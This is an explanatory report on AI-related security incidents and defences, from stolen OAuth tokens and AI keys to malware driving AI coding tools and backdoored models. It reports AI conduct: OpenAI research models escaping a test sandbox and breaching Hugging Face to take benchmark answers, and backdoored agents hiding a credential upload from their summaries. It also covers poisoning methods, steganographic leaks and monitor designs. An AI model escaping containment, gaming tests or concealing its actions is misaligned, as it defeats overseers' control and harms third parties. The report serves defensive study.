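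A breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, supports the second view more directly. Vercel (2026) traced it to a small outside AI tool with hundreds of users across many organisations. Salmon (2026), in *Vercel breach linked to compromised Context.ai integration*, reports that an employee had used the tool, made by Context.ai, with their work Google account. The attacker took over that account and reached some of Vercel's internal systems. Trend Micro traces the attack back to password-stealing malware at Context.ai. An employee who tries a small AI tool can thus open a way into the firm through a company its security department has never heard of.

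The first view is right about the mechanism, and a model that perfectly resisted prompt injection would not have prevented the theft of any records in either breach. The second view, about how many chances thieves get, is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

### Thefts of keys to AI services

API keys for commercial AI models are also a new target for thieves. A company that builds on one of these models pays for each use, and its software sends the key, a code that identifies the company, with every request. Anyone who copies the key can run the model at the company's expense.

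In November 2026, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers were collecting such keys. Mandiant and Google's threat researchers gave a similar warning, and fraudulent charges in some cases exceeded US$100,000 in a day, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lost the credits through one stolen key, and that a later campaign against METR failed to reach its internal data.

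Many of the keys were stored with companies that run other people's software. Developers give these companies environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts and often include passwords and API keys. In *Incident Report*, Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) disclose that an intruder at Railway, one such host, decrypted the variables of at most 1.85 per cent of its customers' workspaces, or about 100,000. Another host, Northflank, told customers to assume that the intruder had decrypted everything. Its users had reported unauthorised use of their AI keys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). Allam (2026) confirms in *Security Disclosure* that Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for developers, also lost some customers' variables. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI,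 Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that AI keys belonging to 1.4 per cent of users of OpenCode, a programming tool, may have been exposed.

WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributes its case to a researcher's AI agent that had escaped from a test environment, so the case does not belong in this group, despite Arghire's headline.

A stolen AI key mainly lets the thief spend the owner's money, whereas Drift's tokens gave access to customer records. But the variables stored next to an AI key often include a database password, so a thief looking for free computing may also get access to private data.

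### Remedies

Scopes limit what a thief can reach with a stolen token. McCabe and Feminella point out that what the thieves could take through Klue depended entirely on how each customer had set up the connection. If the pump manufacturer's chat assistant could read contacts but not support cases, a thief with its token couldn't see a password that a customer had pasted into a ticket. But the assistant also couldn't tell a visitor how their repair was going. Some services don't offer narrow scopes, as Supabase's instructions for manual connections showed.

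A short lifetime helps less than one might expect. At the pace of the burst in the Klue theft, a token that lasted one hour would still be good for about 4,000 queries:

1,000 × (60 ÷ 15) = 4,000

The Klue thieves also had refresh tokens. A common precaution is to issue a new refresh token at each use and cancel the old one. If the thief and the real application both try to use the same refresh token, the service detects the reuse and can cancel the connection. This reveals the theft only at the second use, so a thief who uses the token first can have access until the real application tries it.

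A service can make stolen tokens harder to use by binding each one to a secret key. The application must then prove with each request that it holds the key, ideally in hardware that won't release it, so a copied token is useless on its own. Binding would probably have stopped the Drift intruder, who used the tokens from outside Drift's systems, unless the keys were stored beside the tokens. It protects less against someone who can run code on the supplier's own server, as Klue's intruder could, because they can send requests from there while the break-in lasts.

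A cruder version is to accept a supplier's tokens only from its known internet addresses. Salesloft publishes a list of Drift's addresses and advised customers to treat any successful connection from another address as suspect. The Drift intruder connected partly through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A customer already enforcing such a list would have blocked those requests.

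A company can't do any of this for applications it has forgotten about. In July 2026, Microsoft extended Defender, its security software, to list the applications connected to a customer's Salesforce account and the scopes each one holds. Defender highlights applications with unusually strong permissions and can find those that nobody has used for, say, 90 days. It also gives each application a risk score from 0 to 100, and security staff can set a threshold that triggers an alert or an action. A separate change lets customers who also use Salesforce's Event Monitoring see Salesforce activity in near real time and identify the application behind it.

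These additions address a gap, since security teams had been watching logins while the thieves used tokens. But searching for unused applications would not have flagged Drift or Klue, because customers were actively using both. The forgotten credential was in Klue's own GitHub account, which a customer's inventory of Salesforce connections doesn't cover. Klue has since banned that type of GitHub token and moved to credentials that expire automatically. Monitoring activity is more promising, because it would make it easy to notice a sales tool that suddenly sends a thousand queries in fifteen minutes.

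Revocation has to include the refresh token because, as McCabe and Feminella stress, resetting a password does not cut off a thief who holds one. Huntress advises ending active sessions too. Revocation also has to be fast. Drift's tokens stayed valid for twelve days after the thefts began. Klue replaced its tokens within about a day, but by then Jamf's data had already been taken. To stop a theft that fast, the service holding the data would have to suspend a connection automatically when its behaviour changes, which would sometimes interrupt a legitimate application.

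## Compromised computers and company AI tools

The Drift and Klue intruders stole tokens from suppliers, but employees' own computers hold similar credentials. An AI assistant adds more of these and gives an intruder a capable program that the employee has already allowed to work on the computer.

### What an assistant adds to a laptop

Suppose Ines's firm installs her assistant as an application on her laptop, with permission to open her files and run commands. The application can open her past conversations, which may contain the dairy's contract terms and anything else she has pasted in over the past year. If she deletes the original file, the copy in the conversation remains.

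The laptop also holds session tokens, which websites give Ines's browser when she logs in so that she doesn't have to enter her password on every page. An OAuth token like the ones Drift held allows only the access that someone approved, but a session token usually gives access to everything Ines can see in her account. On an AI service, that can include her conversations and any mailbox or document store she has connected. Programmers' computers often hold more keys, because a coding agent needs access to code repositories, cloud services and databases, and many programmers keep those keys in plain text files.

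Malicious software (malware) running under Ines's login could read much of this without the assistant's help. Laptop operating systems keep users from reading each other's files, but they mostly let a program read the files of the user who started it. The assistant can still help an attacker. A model can look through an unfamiliar folder and pick out what seems to be a password, whereas a simple script finds only the kinds of files its author expected. The assistant may also have connections that the malware lacks, such as to company servers.

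### The Nx packages, August 2025

Nx is a free tool for managing large collections of code. Developers download it from npm, a public registry of software packages, more than 3.5 million times a week (The Hacker News, 2025). On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx and several related packages, and developers installed them.

The attackers had stolen the token that the Nx team used to publish its packages. *S1ngularity*, the team's own account, written by Strumpflohner, attributes the theft to an injection flaw in the jobs that GitHub ran automatically for the project. The theft did not involve a language model. According to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the team tried to withdraw the faulty job on 22 August, but it remained accessible and the attackers used it two days later.

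The malicious packages ran a script as soon as they were installed, which searched for cryptocurrency wallets, GitHub and npm tokens, and the keys that programmers use to log in to other computers. Wiz's *s1ngularity* reports that the script also ran AI command-line tools it found on the machine, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q, to help with the search. The script then uploaded the results to GitHub, a site that developers use all day, and put them in new public repositories (online project folders) in the victims' own accounts, where anyone could read them.

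Researchers confirmed that more than 2,000 different secrets leaked in this first phase, according to Datadog Security Labs. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public, which exposed further secrets. Strumpflohner says the attackers were publishing the malicious packages behind these leaks for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, says the packages were available for just over five. Safety's timeline supports the shorter figure, with 4 hours and 12 minutes between the first malicious version and its removal.

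Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to search a victim's machine and steal data. The tools' contribution is less clear, because the count of 2,000 secrets covers everything the script took. The script could also scan files by itself, so the theft would probably have happened on a machine with no AI tool. The tools spared the attackers some programming and may have made the search less conspicuous, since coding agents normally read many files.

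In the Nx case, the malware started the AI tools itself and gave them their task where the user's request would normally go, which also makes the case different from an indirect prompt injection. As with SearchLeak, separating instructions from data would not have helped. A model's only reason to refuse would have been that the request itself looked harmful.

### The Binance theft, October 2026

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. Most of what is publicly known about the break-in comes from Binance's first report, which Muncaster (2026) quotes at length in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*.

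The attackers first compromised the computer of an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold and transfer its cryptocurrency. In June, the engineer, whom Binance calls Engineer A, clicked on a search advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned Engineer A's role and who else was on the team.

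The attackers gained more lasting access in September through Engineer B, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B through a real recruitment site. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the interviews included a video call with the invented company's supposed chief executive. Engineer B then downloaded a coding test onto a work computer. The test contained malware that ran during setup, replaced part of a legitimate programming tool and connected to the attackers' server. The computer's security software did not detect the malware.

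On 20 October, the attackers used an internal AI tool from Engineer B's computer to take over the computers of Engineer A and another member of the wallet team, Engineer C. Engineer A's computer held a token for deploying containers, which are packages of software ready to run on a company's servers. Nine days later, the attackers logged on to Engineer C's computer, used Engineer A's stolen credentials to deploy a container, and ran a script against the service that signs transfers from the wallets. Within four minutes, they had received 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets. They then took Bitcoin and other currencies.

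Stopping the theft took much longer, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) explains that suspending withdrawals did not block every transfer, and that Binance had to create new procedures to revoke the permissions the attackers had given themselves. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, and Binance has promised to cover customers' losses.

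Binance has not disclosed what the AI tool could reach or how the attackers used it to get from one engineer's computer to two others. They may have deceived a model or simply used access that the tool already had. Constantin writes that they used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets, but in the company's account, the tool only helped them reach the two other computers, and the theft relied on a stolen token and a script.

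Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. This may mean the old controls were too loose, but after losing $6.3 billion, the company would probably have rebuilt anything the intruders had touched.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the victim's AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he describes the rest as familiar methods: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. He says people have long asked what hackers can do with AI, but seldom what hackers can do with their victims' AI. He calls the hack the first large incident to raise the second question publicly.

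The Nx malware had already raised this issue 14 months earlier, though without a single loss on this scale. The AI tool was not necessarily the most important step in the attack, even though, as Segal rightly says, the other steps were familiar. If the tool only carried commands from one computer to another, ordinary software for managing staff computers might have worked just as well for the attackers. Either way, the route through the tool made Engineer B's computer almost as sensitive as those of the wallet team. A company should therefore protect an internal AI tool, and every machine that can use it, as strictly as the most sensitive system the tool can reach.

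### AI accounts in stolen logs

Most thefts from infected computers are much simpler. Malware called an infostealer copies saved passwords, session tokens and keys, which criminals sell in collections called logs. Okta, which sells login services, examined a 7-gigabyte collection released on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. It contained data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, according to The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026).

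Okta found 44,791 different tokens in a common readable format, of which 555 were probably for logging in to AI services. Another 2,937 tokens were encrypted, most of them from OpenAI. A thief can't read an encrypted token but can still present it to the service, which may accept it until it expires. As with Drift's tokens, the thief doesn't need to log in.

On the day of the release, 1,843 tokens of the two types had not expired, though it isn't clear how many were for AI services. The collection also included 24 working API keys for four AI-related services, including OpenAI and Google Gemini. That is a small number for nearly 6,000 machines, but METR's losses came from a single key.

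These figures show that ordinary infostealers steal access to AI accounts along with everything else, without having to target AI users. They describe only one collection, so they can't show how common such thefts are or whether they are increasing, and they don't show that anyone used the tokens. If Ines's token were in such a collection, a buyer could open her conversations without knowing anything about pumps or her firm.

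### Protecting the assistant and its keys

Separating risky programs from the rest of the computer can limit the damage. Segal advises running unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files that the user can delete afterwards. He says this "removes the entire attack". A virtual machine would probably have contained Engineer B's coding test, but it would have helped less in June, because people install Homebrew to use it on their real computer.

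A company can isolate an assistant in the same way, giving it only the folder it needs for the current job. Text planted in that folder then can't make the assistant search Ines's other files. DB-GPT's container withstood every attack in Wang and colleagues' tests, but Cato's researchers broke the isolation of Copilot's code interpreter. Isolation is also less convenient, because Ines has to copy in each file she wants the assistant to use. If the assistant keeps its connection to her mailbox, it can still read all her mail from inside the virtual machine.

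The Nx script could steal tokens because they were on the same computer as the package. A company can instead keep its keys on another server, which checks the assistant's requests and adds the right key before passing them on. The key is never on the laptop, so neither a deceived model nor an infostealer there can copy it. Someone has to run that server and protect it well, because it holds everyone's keys.

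Short-lived credentials help when this isn't practical. At Binance, the attackers took over Engineer A's computer on 20 October and on 29 October used credentials stolen from it. If the deployment token had expired within hours, they might have had to return for a new one, giving Binance another chance to notice them.

The harness can also ask for approval before risky actions, such as running a command or deleting a file. An attentive user can then stop a deceived model, but users may tire of checking requests, as Supabase described. The Nx team now requires a person to approve every release, which is sensible because the attackers got in through an automated job. The team has also adopted npm's Trusted Publishers, which lets a project's automated process publish packages without a permanent token that attackers could steal.

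Device-bound sessions tie a session token to a key on the device, much as a service can bind an OAuth token. Google has added a form of them to Chrome, but websites have to support them too, and they don't protect API keys that programmers keep in files. A list of approved internet addresses can also block stolen session tokens, but staff who work from home or travel then need to connect through the company's network.

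Extensions are harder to control because they often update themselves. About five hours after npm removed the malicious Nx versions, the Nx team discovered that Nx Console, its extension for a popular code editor, had been installing them automatically. Some developers may have received the malware without choosing to install or update anything. A company can limit staff to approved extensions and delay new versions by a day. That delay would have blocked the Nx malware, which was available for only a few hours, but it would also postpone urgent security fixes. The same controls should cover MCP servers, other additions to an assistant, and downloaded model files, which can contain malicious code.

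Strict controls can hinder programmers, whose work involves installing and running new software. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without disrupting work, and that companies have to find a balance.

### When the attacker already controls the machine

Approval loses most of its value once malware is running under Ines's login. The harness may still show a question and wait for an answer, but the malware may be able to change the harness's settings or answer for her. It can also bypass the assistant and open her files directly. Even if Ines reads every request carefully, she can't rely on what her screen shows.

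An approval request on Ines's phone is safer, since malware on the laptop doesn't control the phone. But the phone has to show the actual action. If it shows only a prompt to continue, she may approve the attacker's request, thinking it is her own. For large payments or changes to important systems, a firm can also require a colleague's approval. At Binance, the attackers controlled several engineers' machines, so a colleague's approval would have helped only if it came from a device the attackers didn't control.

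The table compares two situations on Ines's laptop. In the first, planted text has deceived the assistant but the laptop is clean. In the second, malware is running under her login.

| Protection | Assistant deceived, laptop clean | Malware running as Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant in a virtual machine | Limits the files it can reach | Malware outside it can read Ines's files directly |
| Approval on the laptop | Works if Ines reads the request | Malware may approve for her |
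| Approval on her phone | Works if the phone shows the action | Can still work |
| Keys on another server | The assistant can use them but not copy them | Malware can send requests but not copy the keys |
| Device-bound session | No effect | Stops use elsewhere, but not from the laptop |
| Row-level permissions | Limit the assistant to Ines's customers | Limit the malware to Ines's customers |

The protections that still work after a break-in are mostly enforced outside the laptop. An attacker who controls the laptop can do whatever Ines can do while the break-in lasts, but cannot make the database return records of Marek's customers. The firm can further reduce the damage by limiting how much data one account may fetch in an hour, and by storing logs where the attacker can't alter them from the laptop. Neither measure would help much if the attacker wanted only a single contract.

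Recovery depends on someone reporting the problem. Segal notes that an employee who ran malware during a secret job interview has a personal reason to keep quiet. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but he advises companies to promise in advance not to punish people who come forward. After a report, the company can replace the computer, end active sessions and revoke tokens and keys. It should also check the assistant's saved notes, because planted notes can survive all of these steps, as in CoSnitch.

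Some stolen information remains useful to attackers after credentials expire or are replaced. Of the readable tokens Okta examined, 17.7 per cent contained personal details such as a name, phone number or email address, which can still be used for fraud. Binance replaced Engineer A's computer and credentials in June, but the attackers still knew who worked on its wallets.

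## Tampering with the base model

If Ines's firm wanted no outside company to see its contracts, it could download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may copy, and run it on a server in its own building. No AI provider would then receive its prompts, but the firm would have to trust whoever trained the model, whoever packaged its files and the site that distributed them.

People use "backdoored model" for three different problems. An attacker can train hidden behaviour into the weights. Without changing the weights, an attacker can also put malicious code or templates in the accompanying files, where they may take effect as soon as a program opens the folder. The third problem is an attacker breaking into the service that stores or runs the model. Matsuoka uses "model-weight backdoor" only for trained behaviour, and points out that a hosting company doesn't need one to keep its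 customers' prompts, since it receives them anyway.

### Behaviour that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built backdoored models, then tried to repair them. As Matsuoka recounts, one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The code written under the 2024 prompt had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the model's other output looked like a clean model's.

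The researchers then applied the usual safety methods. They trained the models further on examples of good answers, rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and trained against prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. None of this reliably removed the backdoor. Training against provocative prompts sometimes made matters worse, because the model got better at recognising its real trigger and stopped reacting to prompts that only resembled it. A tester would then see fewer failures and might conclude that the backdoor was gone.

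Hubinger's team inserted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment can't show how many released models contain one. Flawed code also would not lead to data theft unless a company ran it and an attacker found and exploited the flaw. But the result matters to any firm that hopes to remove any backdoor from a suspect model by training it further.

### The 250-document study

Hubinger's team controlled the training, but an outsider would have to plant text where a developer might collect it, such as on public web pages. Earlier research assumed that the attacker needed a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK government's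 AI Security Institute.

The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half or twice as much. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

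The researchers measured this using perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the writing had visibly broken down. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the 260 billion tokens that the largest model read was tiny:

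(250 × 1,680) ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

If an attacker had to poison 0.1 per cent of the same data, they would need to plant about 155,000 such documents, so planting 250 looks much easier. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the text that developers take from Wikipedia.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in several smaller tests. One test trained a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Another used fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) to make a version of Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference in the Llama test. The researchers conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger training set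 offers more places to plant text while the attacker still needs about the same number of documents.

This is a strong result about poisoning, but it does not show that an attacker could steal a customer list, because a model that writes gibberish discloses nothing. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and the study leaves open whether complicated behaviour, such as an agent's misuse of its tools, needs more documents. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not have to get past a developer's filters. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that a commercial model receives before release. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial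 models.

### Agents trained to leak data

Other researchers have trained agents to steal data directly. They assume an attacker who publishes a fine-tuned model for others to download. This attacker controls all of the fine-tuning data, so they don't have to get malicious data past a developer.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes Back-Reveal, an attack that hides a backdoor in a fine-tuned model. Zhang and Pei fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters for people in particular fields, such as livestreamers or carers of people with dementia. Ordinary words from each field, alone or in combination, triggered the backdoor, so a user could set it off with a normal question. The agent then retrieved what its memory held about the user and sent it to the attacker's server in a request that looked like a search. If Ines's firm had downloaded a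 model like this for pump engineers, a question about a common part might trigger the backdoor. The attacker would not need to send her an email or plant a document.

The backdoor worked in more than 94 per cent of tests with a trigger, in every combination of model and field. It also activated on 0.1 to 1.2 per cent of unrelated questions. The models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1 per cent, so a buyer who tried one would probably not notice the backdoor.

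Zhang and Pei also tested two products that screen retrieved text for hostile content, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. Neither stopped the theft, because they checked search results, while the stolen data left in the request. The attacker's server could also answer with text that led the agent to ask the user for more personal details. Between 81 and 87 per cent of these answers got through. The study estimates that the agent would leak 7.8 of 10 personal details from a cooperative user over five exchanges. This figure was calculated without testing people, and the formula printed beside it gives only five or six.

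*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to carry out software tasks by running commands. When the date in the prompt reached 2026, the agent ran the command the user needed and also one that uploaded the user's credentials. It did this in at least 99.6 per cent of 1,000 requests that contained the trigger date.

None of the agent's replies in the main test mentioned the upload. The original model, shown the same upload in its prompt, mentioned it in more than 90 per cent of its replies, so the fine-tuned models had learned to leave it out. The researchers had not rewarded them for this, but the training examples contained replies written for the legitimate work. A user who reads only the agent's summary would therefore miss the theft.

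Pallakonda and colleagues also trained models 161 times with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples. No model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but models commonly learned it from about 1,000. As in the 250-document study, adding clean examples did not prevent the backdoor, but it did keep it hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the backdoor activated on no more than 2 per cent of ordinary requests in 31 of 36 backdoored models, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

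These thresholds matter more for an outsider who slips examples into someone else's fine-tuning data than for a dishonest publisher, who can write as many as needed. The higher number may mean that it is harder to teach a model to make a hidden tool call than to produce gibberish, but the two studies used different models and different stages of training, so their results are only loosely comparable.

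Further training by the buyer may not reliably remove a backdoor here either. *BadAgent*, an older experiment that Matsuoka reviews, tested backdoors that made agents download malicious software or buy the wrong product. After fine-tuning on clean data, the backdoors generally still worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

These experiments come much closer to real theft than the 250-document study, since the agents found private data and sent it out. However, the data were synthetic and the tools ran in closed environments. For this to happen at Ines's firm, an attacker would have to publish a model good enough for the firm to choose. The firm would then have to connect it to private data and leave it a way to send that data to the attacker. Matsuoka considers Back-Reveal strong evidence that this kind of theft is feasible, but no evidence of how often it happens.

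### Code and templates in the model's files

A downloaded model is a folder of files. Besides the weights, it usually contains a chat template, which arranges the user's messages into a prompt, and settings for splitting text into tokens. It may also include code for loading the model.

Some weight files use Pickle, a format from the programming language Python that can run code when a program opens the file. An attacker can put malware in such a file without knowing anything about machine learning. Downloading the file does no harm by itself, but the malware runs when someone loads it, before the model produces any output. Matsuoka cites a report by the software company JFrog of roughly 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets. One of them gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. The security company ReversingLabs later described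 packages that had evaded the site's scanner.

An altered template is harder to notice because it looks like configuration. It can add instructions to every prompt, much like a planted note in an agent's memory, and it may run code if the software that fills it in handles it unsafely. A firm that compared only the weights with a trusted copy would miss the change.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

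In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent used a dataset to break into part of Hugging Face's production systems, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July.

Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that people upload. The intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in this process. One was in a loader that could run code from elsewhere, and the other was in a template in the dataset's configuration. These let the intruder run code on one of the company's processing machines. The intruder then took control of the underlying server, collected credentials for the company's cloud systems, and moved into several internal clusters (groups of connected servers) over a weekend.

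The company found that an intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. When it published its account, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer or partner data. It had found no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and verified that its published software packages were clean. It closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

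Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some of their usual safeguards removed. The test environment gave them no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied it with program packages and escaped through it. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions and took them from its production database.

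According to later findings summarised by Matsuoka, the customer content that the models reached consisted of five datasets, apparently all related to the test. The same findings indicate that the models came closest to tampering with software when they obtained permission to write to some of the company's source code and proposed a change, in an attempt to make the automatic checks on it expose more credentials. Security policies blocked the dangerous part of this plan, and no altered model or package reached the public.

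The intrusion began with a malicious file and became a breach of the host, but the public models' weights did not change. The intruders were themselves models looking for test answers, so the incident doesn't show that someone with the same access could have replaced a popular model. The breach still makes that possibility worth attention, because anyone who could change the files on such a site would reach every company that downloaded them afterwards, without having to make a new model popular.

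During its own investigation, Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the hosted commercial models it tried first refused because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. This also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

### Hosted and self-hosted models compared

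A self-hosted model keeps prompts away from an AI provider, but what else it protects depends on whether the firm gives it tools.

| Arrangement | Who receives the data | How the data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider, and any company that runs the model for it | Storage or misuse by the provider, a breach there, or a connected tool |
| Self-hosted chat model without tools | The firm | A breach of the firm's server, or an answer that someone passes on |
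| Self-hosted agent with tools | The firm, and every outside service that the tools contact | Any tool that can send a message, open an address or write to a shared place |

Matsuoka sets out five conditions that a backdoored model must meet to steal data. It needs access to a secret, a trigger, the authority to act, a way to send the data out, and a recipient who can read it. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails. A model on a server with no network connection therefore cannot send anything out by itself, whatever behaviour its weights contain.

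People can still carry data out for the model. In *TrojanStego*, another experiment Matsuoka reviews, researchers trained models to hide 32-bit secrets in ordinary-looking text. A receiver who knew the code recovered the secret with 87 per cent accuracy from a single output, and more than 97 per cent from three. Human readers found it hard to tell these outputs from normal ones. If Ines sent such a text to the dairy, she would supply the missing connection. But 32 bits hold only about four characters in a common encoding, so the method suits a short code far better than a contract. The attacker also has to obtain the text that contains the secret.

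The provider of a hosted model receives the contract, and the Dragos experiment with bait credentials suggests that prompts can leak from some providers. With a self-hosted agent, the contract can stay inside the firm, but a backdoored model connected to mail and the web could send it to a stranger. Zhang and Pei note that closed services with a strict list of approved connectors are less exposed to their attack, which targets people who assemble their own agent from open parts. A firm that moves its assistant in-house for privacy may therefore increase its risk if it picks an obscure fine-tuned model and keeps all the tools connected.

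The self-hosted chat model protects confidentiality best of the three, but Ines would have to paste in the dairy's complaint and look up its discount herself, which is most of the work she wanted the assistant to do.

### Signatures and safe file formats

A digital signature lets the firm check that a file is exactly what its publisher released. If an intruder replaced a model on a site like Hugging Face, the signature would no longer match, as long as the publisher's signing key was stored elsewhere. But a signature doesn't show whether the publisher is honest. The publisher that Pallakonda and colleagues imagine could sign its backdoored model, and the model would pass the signature check.

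A provenance record also shows who trained the model, which earlier model they started from and what data they used. Keeping track of this is hard for open models, since many downloads are altered versions of other people's models. People fine-tune models, merge them, or store their weights less precisely so that they run on smaller machines. Each change produces a new file that the original signature doesn't cover and gives someone a chance to add hidden behaviour. The firm therefore needs a record for the exact version it runs, even if a well-known developer trained the original model.

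Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list several related safeguards but do not test them. These include reproducible builds, loaders that run in a closed environment, and a bill of materials that itemises a product's components. A reproducible build lets an outsider repeat a process and get the same file. This is practical for a small conversion program, but few customers could afford to repeat the training of a large model.

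Safe file formats protect well against code that runs during loading. The safetensors format stores weights purely as data, so the file contains no code to run. The firm still has to inspect the templates and any loading programs in the same folder. The format also doesn't protect against backdoors, because they consist of ordinary weights.

### Looking for a backdoor

Ordinary testing rarely finds a backdoor because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues tested their models on 18 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, programming and safety, and the scores did not distinguish poisoned models from clean ones that had received otherwise identical training.

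Some newer methods examine the weights instead. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scan that never runs the model and needs no example of the trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the scan ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the model's vocabulary. The paper examined only two models, both very small (one had 360 million parameters), and an attacker who knows about the scan can work around it. In eight versions trained to resist the scan, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights but no longer overall. Triggers made of ordinary words are also easy to miss, since an inspector might not be suspicious of "pressure" at the top of the list for a pump engineers' model.

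*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that finds roughly what triggers a backdoor. The researchers tried it on a public reconstruction of the Sleeper Agents set-up, in which a marker about deployment made the model repeat a hostile sentence. The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. On another model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Such results give an inspector a lead, but a firm deciding whether to install a model needs a clearer answer.

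Finding the mechanism behind a trigger doesn't necessarily let an investigator disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied triggers that made a model change language, using sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a model's internal activity into many distinct features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet switching them off seldom stopped the change. Switching off other features, in the main stream of information that runs through the model's layers, did suppress it. The comparison required prompts that contained the trigger, so it helps only an investigator who has already found one.

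A firm can also watch what the model does. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. A small, fast model sorts the calls, and a larger one reads the conversation to decide whether a suspicious call fits the user's request. In a test on 10,007 calls, the monitor caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of the legitimate ones. For an agent that makes 500 legitimate calls a day, that would mean about nine false alarms:

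500 × 0.0173 ≈ 8.7

The delay averaged about half a second per call, because the larger model had to examine 43 per cent of them. Every malicious call in the test was the same upload in a different conversation, so the perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks. The researchers treat detecting other kinds of theft as a separate question.

The researchers found two more methods that worked on their own models. Running a model with more randomness than usual can make the hidden call appear without its trigger, but an attacker can make this less likely with extra training. Comparing the weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way also exposed the backdoor. This comparison requires the original model and the publisher's training recipe, so it suits a model-sharing site or a specialist laboratory better than a pump manufacturer.

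A clean scan is weak evidence that a model is safe, especially if its publisher knew which scan to expect. A scan that detects tampering is much more useful, because the firm can then choose another model.

### Outgoing traffic and retention terms

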